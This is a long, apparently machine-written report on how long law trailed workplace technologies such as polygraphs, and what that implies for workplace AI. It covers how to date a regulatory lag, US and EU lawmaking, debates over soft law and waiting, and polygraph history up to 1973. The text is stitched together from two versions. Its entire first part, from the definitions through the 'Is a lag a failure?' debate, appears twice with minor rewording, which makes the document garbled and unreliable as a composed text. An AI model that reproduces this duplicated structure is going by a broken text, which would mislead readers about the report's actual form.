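# How Long Regulation Trailed New Workplace Technologies, and What That Implies for Workplace AI

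## What counts as adoption, as regulation and as the lag between them?

Regulatory lag in the workplace is the time between employers adopting a technology and the law binding them in how they use it. American employers adopted lie detectors, drug tests, telephone and email monitoring, electronic timekeeping and GPS tracking mostly before any law addressed these tools by name. Employers now use artificial intelligence to screen applicants, assign shifts, set pay and choose whom to dismiss. Some binding rules on these uses exist and others are pending. The obvious way to estimate how long the rest will take is to look at the older technologies. Forecasters call this method, predicting a case from the record of similar past cases, reference class forecasting.

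Measuring the lag requires a date for each technology's adoption and another for its regulation. Both dates are hard to choose because employers take up a new tool over years or decades, and the law that follows tends to come in pieces, from different governments, with different effects.

### Starting and stopping the clock

The lag could be measured from invention, first regular commercial use or common use. Invention is usually the easiest to document because patents carry dates, but a device in a laboratory does not affect anyone's job. First regular commercial use begins when an employer pays for the technology routinely rather than as a trial. Common use begins when a substantial share of employers have it. A tenth of large employers is a reasonable threshold, but surveys rarely start early enough to record the year a technology crossed it, so the nearest available figure often has to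 be used. Adoption means use by employers, so it includes first regular commercial use and common use but not invention.

Regulation has at least four possible start dates: the first state law, the first national law, the day a law takes effect, and the first time a court or agency enforces it against an employer.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an engineer patents a wristband that measures fatigue in 1950. A trucking firm begins buying it for its drivers in 1960, and by 1980 a tenth of large employers use it. In 1985 one state makes employers tell workers what the wristband records. In 1998 Congress forbids employers to fire anyone over a reading. That law takes effect in 2000, and a court first orders an employer to pay damages under it in 2003. The lag in years is then any of the following:

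| Clock starts at | First state law (1985) | National law passed (1998) | National law in effect (2000) | First enforcement (2003) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention (1950) | 35 | 48 | 50 | 53 |
| First commercial use (1960) | 25 | 38 | 40 | 43 |
| Common use (1980) | 5 | 18 | 20 | 23 |

All twelve figures are correct, so someone who thinks the law keeps up will cite the 5 years from common use to the first state law, and someone who thinks it doesn't will cite the 40 years from first commercial use to a national law in effect. The 40-year count includes two decades in which few firms owned a wristband, and it would be odd to blame Congress for ignoring a device that only a handful of trucking companies used. The 5-year count leaves out those companies' drivers, who wore the wristband from 1960, and it reflects only one state's law. If that state had 3 percent of the nation's workers,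 the other 97 percent still had no rule in 1986. So a lag means little without its start and end dates. If Congress had never acted, the national lag would have no end date, only a minimum length, which statisticians call a censored case.

With real statutes, the possible end dates for the lag can be even further apart. The AI Act, the EU's general AI law, entered into force in August 2024. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) reports that, following amendments in 2026, the act applies generally from 2 August 2026. But the core requirements for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include software for hiring and managing workers, apply only from 2 December 2027. The lag for workplace software could therefore end in August 2024 or more than three years later, depending on which date is used.

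The length of the lag also depends on which official action ends it. Liu, who writes about robots, counts a response as substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, starts a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and early consultations do not count. For employers' use of technology, a stricter test makes more sense, in which only a binding rule ends the lag, meaning a statute, regulation or court ruling that employers must obey on pain of penalty or liability. Under Liu's test, the lag could end when an agency opens a review, possibly years before any employer has to do anything differently.

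### Notice rules, use restrictions and mandates

In the wristband example, the state's law is a notice rule, which lets employers go on using the wristband as they like provided they tell their workers. The law from Congress is a use restriction, which forbids some use of a technology or sets conditions on it that go beyond notice. The notice rule does not help a worker who wants to keep her job after a bad reading, except perhaps by giving her time to look for another employer, so 1985 is arguably too early a date for when the law caught up.

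A binding rule can also be a mandate, which requires employers to use a technology, as an early US law did with railroad safety equipment. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) reports that of the 94,787 new freight cars in the United States in 1890, only 16,287, about one in six, had train brakes, and around a third had automatic couplers. Both devices saved workers' lives, but railroads had little reason to buy them because courts held that employees who took a dangerous job had accepted its risks. In 1893 Congress made safety equipment compulsory and removed that defence for railroads that did not install it.

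The lag should be measured separately for each kind of rule. A notice rule places little burden on an employer, so one would expect it to meet less resistance than a use restriction and to arrive sooner. An average of the two would mostly reflect how many of each were in the sample. Including mandates would distort the average more, because they require a technology's use instead of limiting it. The 1893 lag measures how long workers waited for a machine that protected them. When a technology tests or watches workers, however, a mandate means more testing and watching, and counting it as "regulation" would wrongly date the start of restraint. Some technologies have become subject to all three kinds of rule at different times, so the report should give three lags for each of them.

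### How the rules are made in the United States and the EU

In the United States, Congress can pass statutes for the whole country, and state legislatures can pass them for their own states. Federal and state agencies can write regulations if a statute authorizes them to. Federal agencies normally publish a draft, take comments and then issue a final version, which affected businesses can challenge in court. Agencies also publish guidance, which explains how they read the law but does not bind employers as a regulation does. Courts make rules too, by deciding that an existing law covers a new practice.

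Agency rulemaking has slowed over the decades. Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes how required analyses, internal reviews and the expectation of lawsuits have piled up until agencies avoid writing rules at all, which administrative lawyers call ossification. Some agencies issue guidance instead, but guidance does not end the lag.

When state and federal law conflict, federal law prevails under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that preemption can be express, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, or implied. An earlier edition, *Federal Preemption* (2019), says preemption is implied when federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for the states, or when a state law makes it impossible to obey both laws or obstructs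 what Congress set out to do. Congress can also set only a minimum standard and preserve stricter state laws, which Duke University (2022) calls floor preemption. A federal ceiling bars states from going further.

Under a federal floor, states can keep adding rules, so each state's lag is still measured separately. A federal ceiling stops states from adding rules and can also cancel existing ones, which reopens the lag for workers those rules covered.

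The EU makes binding law in two main forms. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state. A directive sets a result that each state must achieve by passing its own law, a step called transposition. EUR-Lex's *European Union directives* gives the usual deadline as two years. If a state misses it, the European Commission can take that state to the Court of Justice and ask for a fine. Until transposition, workers can sometimes rely on a clear and unconditional directive against their own government, but not against a private company.

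The Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, is an example. It helps settle who counts as an employee and gives workers the right to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest those decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). National governments adopted it in the Council on 14 October 2024 after nearly three years of negotiation, according to the blog post *Zero for 27* (2026). They then had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. All but four missed the date, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The Hungarian journalist János Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, lists the four as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. Because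 Hungary missed the deadline, a courier in Budapest cannot yet use the directive in a claim against a private delivery platform, even though the EU adopted it in 2024. Under some conditions, EU law does allow a claim for compensation against the state.

### The pacing problem, and the law that is already there

Law's tendency to move more slowly than technology is commonly called the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes it in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) as a technology changing society before governments can pass laws to protect people. His example is nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a molecular scale. Around 2006, he took part in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law could govern it. Fifteen years later, the United States had no law specific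 to it.

Regulation lags partly because technology changes faster than law. The writer Larry Downes said in 2009 that technology changes "exponentially" while legal systems change "incrementally", a line cited with approval in a 2018 post on the Technology Liberation Front site. The legal process itself has also become slower, which is known as ossification.

Marchant's remedy is soft law, meaning measures that nobody can enforce directly, such as guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards. Soft law is quicker to write than legislation and easier to abandon when it fails. But of the 634 soft-law programmes for AI that Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected, about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised. Such programmes can shorten a lag, though they don't end it. A court may hold a company liable for ignoring principles that have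 become standard in its industry, which makes a voluntary code nearly binding without new legislation.

Bennett Moses is wary of describing law and technology as being in a race, because the image implies that each is at some measurable stage of progress and that a new device faces no law until somebody writes one. She retells Oliver Wendell Holmes's joke about a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a case over a butter churn because he found no law of churns. Property and contract law already covered churns, just as existing law covers most new devices. Bennett Moses argues that legal trouble arises in four situations: when people want a special law to ban, restrict or encourage something new; when it is unclear how an old rule applies; when an old rule covers too much or too little; and when the reason for an old rule has disappeared.

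A technology-neutral law is written in general terms and reaches technologies it does not name. Such laws make lags hard to date, as genetic testing at work shows. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 forbids employers to discriminate over a disability. In 1995 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the act, stated that it protected healthy workers whose tests predicted a future illness. Bennett Moses reads later Supreme Court decisions as implicitly rejecting that view, because the statute speaks of an impairment that "limits" a person now. Congress settled the matter with the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. The lag could therefore end in 1990, 1995 or 2008. Since the 1990 act probably did not cover the practice and the 1995 statement was only guidance, 2008 is the defensible answer. If a court had held that the 1990 act covered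 test results, the date of that ruling would be the better choice, because employers and workers could not have been sure before then.

Careful drafting can only partly keep a law from going out of date, because more general rules last longer but give employers less guidance. Bennett Moses imagines a law that requires every car to have ABS brakes, which would rule out any better brake. A law that sets a maximum stopping distance would treat all brakes alike, but would still disadvantage a future car that protects people without stopping quickly. A law that ordered everyone to preserve human life would never go out of date, but it would give manufacturers no guidance.

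### Is a lag a failure?

Some scholars reject the usual complaint that law is too slow. Crootof and Ard's *Structuring Techlaw* describes a standing dispute between people who think a technology's new features require new law and people who see nothing exceptional and think existing law will do. Dickinson firmly sides with the second group. He argues that legislators who know little about a technology's future write narrow rules that large companies help to shape and that soon fit badly, while courts adapt better by applying broad principles to actual disputes.

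His most relevant evidence is a law that came early and harmed workers, among others. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to target hackers, and later amendments extended it to nearly every machine on the internet. Because it punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", it could plausibly cover an employee who checked personal email against company policy, and employers began using it in disputes with staff. The Supreme Court did not narrow it until 2021.

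Will Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues for patience using the finance concept of a real option, which is the right, but not the duty, to make an investment later. A firm that can delay building a factory until it sees how demand turns out has a valuable option, which it gives up by building today. A regulator who waits has a similar option, so a new rule should be worth more than the flexibility lost by adopting it. Rinehart adds that AI is already subject to governance in the meantime, counting more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the federal level alone.

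The opposing view focuses on the people who are exposed while a rule is delayed. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) write in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, that many earn less than the minimum wage without sick pay or injury insurance, and that they can lose their income overnight when an app deactivates them. A law that arrives in 2028 will seldom compensate people for what they lost in 2026. I think any version of Rinehart's comparison is weakest here, because a firm that delays a factory bears the loss itself, whereas a government that delays a rule leaves much of the loss with workers.

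## What counts as adoption, as regulation and as the lag between them?

Regulatory lag in the workplace is the time between employers adopting a technology and binding law governing how they use it. American employers adopted lie detectors, drug tests, telephone and email monitoring, electronic timekeeping and GPS tracking mostly before any law dealt with these tools by name. Employers now use artificial intelligence to screen applicants, assign shifts, set pay and choose whom to dismiss. Some binding rules on these uses exist and others are pending, and the older technologies are a natural basis for estimating how long the rest will take. Forecasters call this method, predicting a case from the record of similar past cases, reference class forecasting.

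Measuring the lag requires a date for each technology's adoption and a date for its regulation. Both are hard to choose, because employers take up a new tool over years or decades, and the laws that follow tend to come piecemeal, from different governments and with different effects.

### Starting and stopping the clock

Adoption here means use by employers, so the lag can be measured from first regular commercial use or from common use, but not from invention. Invention is usually the easiest to date, because patents carry dates, but a device in a laboratory doesn't affect anyone's job. First regular commercial use begins when an employer pays for the technology routinely and not as a trial. Common use begins when a substantial share of employers have it. A tenth of large employers is a reasonable threshold, although surveys rarely start early enough to show the year a technology crossed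 it, so the nearest available figure often has to be used instead.

Regulation could be dated from at least four points: the first state law, the first national law, the day a law takes effect, or the first time a court or agency enforces it against an employer.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an engineer patents a wristband that measures fatigue in 1950. A trucking firm begins buying it for its drivers in 1960, and by 1980 a tenth of large employers use it. In 1985 one state makes employers tell workers what the wristband records. In 1998 Congress forbids employers to fire anyone over a reading. That law takes effect in 2000, and a court first orders an employer to pay damages under it in 2003. The lag in years is then any of the following:

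| Clock starts at | First state law (1985) | National law passed (1998) | National law in effect (2000) | First enforcement (2003) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention (1950) | 35 | 48 | 50 | 53 |
| First commercial use (1960) | 25 | 38 | 40 | 43 |
| Common use (1980) | 5 | 18 | 20 | 23 |

All twelve figures are correct. Someone who thinks the law keeps up will cite the 5 years from common use to the first state law, and someone who thinks it doesn't will cite the 40 years from first commercial use to a national law in effect. The 40-year count includes two decades in which only a handful of trucking companies used the wristband, and it would be odd to blame Congress for not regulating it then. The 5-year count leaves out those companies' drivers, who wore the wristband from 1960, and treats one state's law as if it covered the country. If that state had 3 percent of the nation's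 workers, the other 97 percent still had no rule in 1986. A lag therefore means little without its start and end dates. If Congress had never acted, the national lag would have a minimum length but no end date, which statisticians call a censored case.

The end of the lag can be harder to date when a statute takes effect in stages. The EU's general AI law, the AI Act, entered into force in August 2024. According to *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), the act as amended in 2026 applies generally from 2 August 2026, but its core requirements for the high-risk systems in Annex III, including software for hiring and managing workers, apply only from 2 December 2027. The measured lag for workplace software is therefore more than three years longer if it ends when those requirements apply rather than when the act entered into force.

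The length of the lag also depends on which official action is taken to end it. Liu, who writes about robots, counts a response as substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, starts a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and early consultations do not count. For employers' use of technology, a stricter test makes more sense, because under Liu's test the lag could end when an agency opens a review, possibly years before any employer has to do anything differently. Under the stricter test, the lag ends only with a binding rule, meaning a statute, regulation or court ruling that employers must obey or face a penalty or liability.

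### Notice rules, use restrictions and mandates

In the wristband example, the state's law is a notice rule, which lets employers use the wristband as they like if they tell their workers. The law from Congress is a use restriction, which forbids some use of a technology or sets conditions on it beyond notice. The notice rule does nothing for a worker who wants to keep her job after a bad reading, except perhaps give her time to look for another employer, so 1985 is probably too early a date for the end of the lag.

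A binding rule can also be a mandate, which requires employers to use a technology, and railroad brakes are an early example. Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) reports in *Recurring Dilemmas* that of the 94,787 new freight cars in the United States in 1890, only 16,287, about one in six, had train brakes, and around a third had automatic couplers. President Benjamin Harrison told Congress in 1891 that consistent use of such devices would sharply cut deaths among railroad employees. Railroads had little reason to buy them, because courts held that people who took a dangerous job had accepted its risks. In 1893 Congress made safety equipment compulsory and took that defence away from railroads that did not install it.

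The lag needs to be measured separately for notice rules, use restrictions and mandates. A notice rule places little burden on an employer, so it is likely to meet less resistance than a use restriction and to arrive sooner. An average of the two would mostly reflect how many of each were in the sample. Including mandates would distort the average more, because a mandate increases the use of a technology instead of limiting it. The 1893 lag measures how long workers waited for a machine that protected them, but a mandate for a technology that tests or watches workers means more testing and watching. Counting that mandate as regulation would wrongly date the start of restraint. A technology can become subject to all three kinds of rule at different times, in which case it has three lags.

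### Who makes the rules in the United States and the EU

In the United States, Congress can pass federal statutes and state legislatures can pass state ones. Federal and state agencies can write regulations if a statute authorizes them to. Federal agencies normally publish a draft, take comments and then issue a final version, which affected businesses can challenge in court. Agencies also publish guidance, which explains how they read the law but does not bind employers as a regulation does. Courts also make rules when they decide that an existing law covers a new practice.

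Agency rulemaking has slowed over the decades. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how required analyses, internal reviews and the expectation of lawsuits have accumulated until agencies increasingly avoid writing rules, which administrative lawyers call ossification. Some agencies issue guidance instead, but guidance does not end the lag.

When state and federal law conflict, federal law prevails under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a principle called preemption. Preemption can be express, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, or implied, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains. An earlier edition, *Federal Preemption* (2019), describes preemption as implied when federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for the states, when it is impossible to obey both laws, or when the state law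 obstructs what Congress set out to do. Congress can also choose to set only a floor, which Duke University (2022) describes as a federal minimum with a clause that preserves stricter state laws. A federal ceiling instead bars states from setting stricter rules.

Whether a federal rule sets a floor or a ceiling affects how lags are measured. Under a floor, states can keep adding rules, so each state still has its own lag. A ceiling stops states from adding rules and can also cancel existing ones, so a lag that had ended can start again for workers who lose a state rule.

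The EU makes binding law in two main forms. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state. A directive sets a result that each state must achieve by passing its own law, a step called transposition. *European Union directives*, a EUR-Lex summary, gives the usual deadline as two years. If a state misses the deadline, the European Commission can take that state to the Court of Justice and ask for a fine. Until transposition, workers can sometimes rely on a clear and unconditional directive against their own government, but not against a private company.

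The Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, shows that the EU can adopt a law years before some workers can rely on it. The directive helps settle who counts as an employee and gives workers rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). National governments adopted it in the Council on 14 October 2024 after nearly three years of negotiation, according to Thoughts of European's blog post *Zero for 27* (2026), and had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Only four did so in time, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026), published the next day. János Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) lists them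 as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. Because Hungary missed the deadline, a courier in Budapest cannot yet use the directive in a claim against a private delivery platform, though under some conditions EU law allows a claim for compensation against the state.

### The pacing problem, and the law that is already there

The pacing problem is the common name for law moving more slowly than technology. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes it in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) as a technology changing society before governments can pass laws to protect people. His example is nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a molecular scale. Around 2006 he took part in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law could govern it. Fifteen years later the United States had no law specific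 to nanotechnology.

The lag has two explanations. The first is that, as Larry Downes put it in 2009, technology changes "exponentially" while legal systems change "incrementally", a line that a 2018 post on the Technology Liberation Front site takes up. The second is ossification, meaning that the legal process itself has become slower.

Marchant's remedy is soft law, meaning measures such as guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that nobody can enforce directly. Soft law is quicker to write than binding rules and easier to abandon when it fails. But Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised. Such programmes don't end a lag, but they can shorten one, because a court may hold a company liable for ignoring principles that have become standard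 in its industry. A voluntary code then becomes close to a binding rule without new legislation.

Bennett Moses is wary of describing law and technology as being in a race, because the image treats both as being at some measurable stage of progress and suggests that no law applies to a new device until somebody writes one. She retells Oliver Wendell Holmes's joke about a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a case over a butter churn because there was no law of churns. The general law of property and contracts could deal with churns, and existing law can deal with many new devices in the same way. Bennett Moses argues that legal problems arise in four situations: when people want a special law to ban, restrict or encourage something new; when it is unclear how an old rule applies; when an old rule covers too much or too little; and when the reason for an old rule has disappeared.

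Technology-neutral laws are written in general terms and cover technologies they do not name. This makes lags hard to date, as with genetic testing at work. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 forbids employers to discriminate over a disability. In 1995 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the act's employment rules, stated that the act protected healthy workers whose tests predicted a future illness. Bennett Moses reads later Supreme Court decisions as implicitly rejecting that view, because the statute refers to an impairment that "limits" a person now. Congress settled the matter with the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. The lag could therefore end in 1990, 1995 or 2008. Since the 1995 statement was guidance and the 1990 act probably did not cover the practice, 2008 is the defensible date. If a court had ruled that the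 act covered test results, the date of that ruling would be a better choice, because employers and workers could not have been sure before then.

Careful drafting can only partly keep a law from going out of date, because more general rules last longer but give employers less guidance. Bennett Moses imagines a law that requires every car to have ABS brakes, which would shut out any better brake. A law that set a maximum stopping distance could treat all existing brakes alike, but it would still unfairly exclude a future car that protected people without stopping quickly. A law that ordered everyone to preserve human life would never go out of date, but it would give manufacturers no guidance.

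### Is a lag a failure?

Some scholars reject the usual complaint that law responds too slowly to technology. Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw*, describe a long-running disagreement between people who think a technology's new features call for new law and people who see nothing exceptional in it and think existing law is enough. Dickinson sides firmly with existing law. He argues that legislators who know little about a technology's future write narrow rules that large companies help to shape and that soon fit the technology badly, while courts adapt better by applying broad principles to actual disputes.

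His most relevant evidence here comes from the workplace. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to target hackers, and later amendments extended it to nearly every computer on the internet. Because it punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", it could plausibly cover an employee who checked personal email against company policy, and employers began using it in disputes with staff. The Supreme Court did not narrow it until 2021. In this case the law came early, and workers were among those harmed as a result.

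*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) argues for patience using the financial concept of a real option, which is the right, but not the duty, to make an investment later. A firm that can wait to see how demand turns out before building a factory has a valuable option, which it gives up by building today. A regulator who waits has a similar option, so a new rule should be worth more than the flexibility it uses up. Rinehart adds that AI is hardly lawless in the meantime, counting more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the federal level alone.

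The opposing view focuses on the people exposed during the wait. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, write that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, that many earn less than the minimum wage without sick pay or injury insurance, and that they can lose their income overnight if an app deactivates them. A law that arrives in 2028 will seldom compensate them for what they lost in 2026. Rinehart's comparison is weakest here, because a firm that delays a factory bears the losses from its own delay, whereas a government that delays a rule leaves much of the loss to workers. Delay also affects employers. Rinehart grants that a regulator's option to wait creates uncertainty for companies, and the European Commission makes the same complaint about late transposition.

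The option also loses value with time. Early on, governments can still steer a technology but do not know what it will do, and by the time they know, changing it has become expensive. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies it to AI. An employer that has rebuilt its hiring around a piece of software will fight a ban harder than one that is still trying it out.

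The value of waiting then depends largely on what anyone learns in the meantime. Liu points out that employment statistics record whether a worker has a job, but generally not whether the worker's tasks, pace or autonomy have changed. An applicant rejected by faulty software may never find out. If nobody collects such facts, a legislature that waits ten years may know little more than when it started.

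## How long did employers use lie detectors before Congress restricted them?

American employers were paying for lie detector tests by 1931, at least 57 years before Congress restricted them in 1988. Legislators learned less in those years than they might have. A House committee concluded in 1965 that no scientific evidence supported the theory behind lie detectors. When Congress asked for a full review in 1983, the reviewers found almost no studies of the tests' most common use, screening job applicants. Between 1965 and 1987, the number of tests that employers gave each year rose between sixfold and ninefold.

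### A police instrument in a bank

A polygraph, the usual lie detector, measures blood pressure with a cuff on the upper arm, breathing with tubes around the chest and sweating with electrodes on two fingers. Pens record all three on a chart during the questioning, and the examiner infers from the chart whether the person lied. But anger, fear, surprise and embarrassment can all produce the same changes as a lie, as senators explained in the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988).

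An Italian criminologist claimed in 1895 that blood pressure could reveal lying, and by the mid-1920s inventors had assembled the basic parts of the modern lie detector. The historian Ken Alder writes in Rorotoko (2009) that this work took place in Berkeley, California, where two followers of the police reformer August Vollmer wanted a humane substitute for brutal interrogation. One of them, Leonarde Keeler, soon found customers outside the police.

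In 1931 a bank that had lost $1,600 asked Keeler to test 54 of its staff. Twelve gave what he read as guilty reactions, and nine of them confessed. The bank's president fired all twelve, then sent every applicant for their jobs to Keeler, who reported that 62 percent had stolen from previous employers. The Saturday Evening Post's *Hard Truths*, which retells the story from a 1948 magazine series, describes businesses repeatedly hiring Keeler through the 1930s and 1940s. He set up his own company in 1939 (Horvath 2008, *Is the Lie Detector an American Obsession?*).

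*Polygraphs in Employment* (Zafran and Stickle, 1984) dates business use of lie detectors to the 1950s, first on existing staff and later on applicants. That is probably when the practice spread, since the bank was already testing applicants in 1931. In 1986 the security director of McKesson, a drug distributor that used the tests heavily, said the company had been testing for 32 years, which would put its start around 1954 (Los Angeles Times, *House Acts to Restrict Use of Lie Tests by Employers*).

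There is little European experience to compare with this. Alder says that only Americans used the machine to vet employees, and that Keeler sold just one abroad, to the London department store Selfridges. Horvath, a polygraph examiner, objects that the technique has spread widely outside the United States since at least the 1950s. But he doesn't separate employers from police forces, so his objection does little to weaken the claim about vetting employees.

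### From a few thousand tests to two million

By the mid-1960s, about 1,500 commercial examiners did some 80 percent of their business for private companies, charging $20 to $30 a test. Truth Verification, Inc. of Dallas gave 26,000 tests in 1963 and 42,000 in 1964, according to *The Polygraph in Private Industry* (Thomas, 1966). Employees usually signed a release beforehand that freed the company from liability, and some releases let the employer fire anyone who refused or failed the test.

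National totals are rough. Zafran and Stickle give 200,000 to 300,000 tests in 1965, more than 500,000 for hiring alone in 1968, and over a million a year from 1981. The last figure was calculated from an estimated 7,000 examiners in 1978, since even one test a day each would exceed a million a year. The Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Limits on Lie Detector Tests* reports an estimate of two million tests for 1987, 90 percent of them given by private employers.

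When polygraph testing became common among large employers is less clear. An official of a Chicago polygraph agency claimed in the 1960s that almost every big company used the tests occasionally, but his agency sold them. The best survey figure comes from *Controversy Over Polygraph Testing Validity*, a chapter of a 1983 review by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. It cites a survey of 143 private firms, 20 percent of which used polygraphs. More than one in ten large employers were therefore using polygraphs before 1983, perhaps as early as the mid-1960s.

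Employers bought the tests because they were losing money to theft and had few cheap ways to stop it. The 1983 review put the losses at up to $10 billion a year, while the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Testing of Employees in Private Industry* (1985) put them at $40 to $50 billion. Keeler claimed that the tests deterred theft, though apparently no one else checked his figures. In one retail chain, he said, 76 percent of staff had been taking company property, and only 3 percent of those employees had done it again when retested a year later.

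### State bans and the ways round them

In 1959, the Massachusetts General Court passed *An Act prohibiting the use of lie detector tests by employers*, which barred employers from making a test a condition of employment. This appears to have been the first state ban. Oregon and California followed in 1963.

So the use restriction came before any notice rule here, the reverse of the expected order. A notice rule would have achieved little, since a person taking a polygraph test already knows about it. Massachusetts added one only in 1986, when it began requiring job applications to include a statement about the ban.

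The 1983 review counted 18 states, plus the District of Columbia, with limits on private testing. Zafran and Stickle counted 22 a year or two later. By 1988, according to the Senate committee, 12 states and the District barred most private employers from requiring or requesting a test. Another 10 let employers request a test but not require one, and 9 had no polygraph law. The remaining 19 licensed examiners, regulated how they ran the tests, or both.

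Licensing polygraph examiners should not count as the end of a lag, because the survey of 143 firms found that employers used polygraphs more in states with licensing. A licence may have made the business look respectable, or states with a lot of testing may have had more reason to license examiners.

Employers could get around even real bans. An employer who could not demand a test could tell a worker that he was suspected of theft and would keep his job if he found some way to prove his innocence. Employers could also take advantage of differences between state laws. A man who applied for a sales job in Maryland, where employers could not require a test, declined to take one. The company said it would assign him to one of its Virginia stores, where he would have to take it. He took the test in Maryland, from a Virginia examiner. The company told senators at a hearing that nobody had ever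 found it in violation of the Maryland statute.

Some workers, mainly those with a union or a lawyer, had protection that did not depend on polygraph laws. From 1964 onward, unions won a series of cases against dismissals based solely on a failed test. By 1988, about 90 percent of the contracts of one large union, the United Food and Commercial Workers, prohibited testing. Juries also awarded damages to workers, including $5 million in Maryland in 1984 to four people whom the Rite-Aid drugstore chain had dismissed for refusing tests.

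The state bans gave Congress evidence that businesses could manage without lie detectors. The Senate committee found no sign that employee theft cost businesses more in states with a total ban than in states where testing was common.

### What the tests could and couldn't show

To investigate a particular theft, examiners generally used the control question technique. They mixed questions about the theft with vague ones about past misdeeds that almost anyone would be uneasy denying, such as whether the person had ever taken something that wasn't theirs. An innocent person should react more to the vague questions, and a thief more to the ones about the theft. With job applicants there was no particular theft to ask about, so examiners mostly compared reactions to questions about dishonesty with reactions to neutral ones. These sessions often lasted only 15 minutes. F. Lee Bailey, a well-known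 advocate of the polygraph, told the committee that they were not polygraph tests at all, and that a proper test took several hours.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Conclusions* summarizes ten field studies of the control question technique in criminal cases that met the reviewers' minimum standards. On average, examiners correctly identified 86.3 percent of guilty people and cleared 76 percent of innocent ones, but wrongly called 19.1 percent of the innocent deceptive. The share of innocent people cleared ranged from 12.5 to 94.1 percent across the studies. The reviewers concluded that the technique did better than chance but with substantial error.

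The reviewers had almost no research on screening to review. Intelligence agencies pointed to three studies. One showed that different examiners read charts alike, but not that they read them correctly. Another tested students, using questions unlike those in real screening. The third examined whether agencies found the polygraph useful, not whether it was accurate. The reviewers concluded that the available research did not establish that screening tests were valid.

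Screening also produces many false accusations when few of the people tested are guilty, because even a small error rate applies to a large number of innocent people. Better examiners could not fix this. The Senate committee said that with 95 percent accuracy, 47 innocent people in every 1,000 tested will be labelled guilty. The committee did not state that this figure assumes 5 percent of those tested, or 50 people, are guilty, but the 1983 review did. The test catches about 47 of the 50 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 950 innocent people, which is also about 47, so half the people who fail are innocent. At 90 percent accuracy, about two innocent people fail for every guilty one.

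The result depends heavily on the share of people who are guilty. The table keeps accuracy at 95 percent and varies only that share.

| Guilty among 1,000 tested | Guilty people who fail | Innocent people who fail | Innocent share of all who fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 98% |
| 50 | 47 | 47 | 50% |
| 620 | 589 | 19 | 3% |

The bottom row uses Keeler's figure of 62 percent for bank applicants. If that many applicants really were thieves, the test would serve an employer reasonably well, so the dispute over screening was partly about how dishonest Americans were. But Keeler got his figure with the polygraph, so it can't be used as evidence that the polygraph works. The figure also covered any past theft from an employer, however small, and such thefts are a poor guide to who would steal from the next one.

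At two million tests a year, the committee's assumptions imply that about 95,000 innocent people would fail. One witness put the minimum at 400,000, not far above the 360,000 or so implied by the average false alarm rate in the field studies, 19.1 percent. The senators acknowledged that their assumption of 95 percent accuracy was generous. But they wrongly applied the figure of 47 innocent people failing per thousand tests to control question tests, where an investigator has usually narrowed the suspects to a few people and the share of guilty ones is much higher. The figure applies to screening, where the 1983 reviewers used it.

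### Fifteen years of bills

Congress first examined the government's own use of lie detectors. House hearings in 1964 found that federal agencies had given 19,796 tests the previous year, not counting the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA, whose numbers were secret. Civil service rules then barred most agencies from screening applicants by polygraph. By 1973 the federal total had fallen to 6,946, even with the NSA included. Applicants for most federal jobs got protection about two decades before applicants to private firms.

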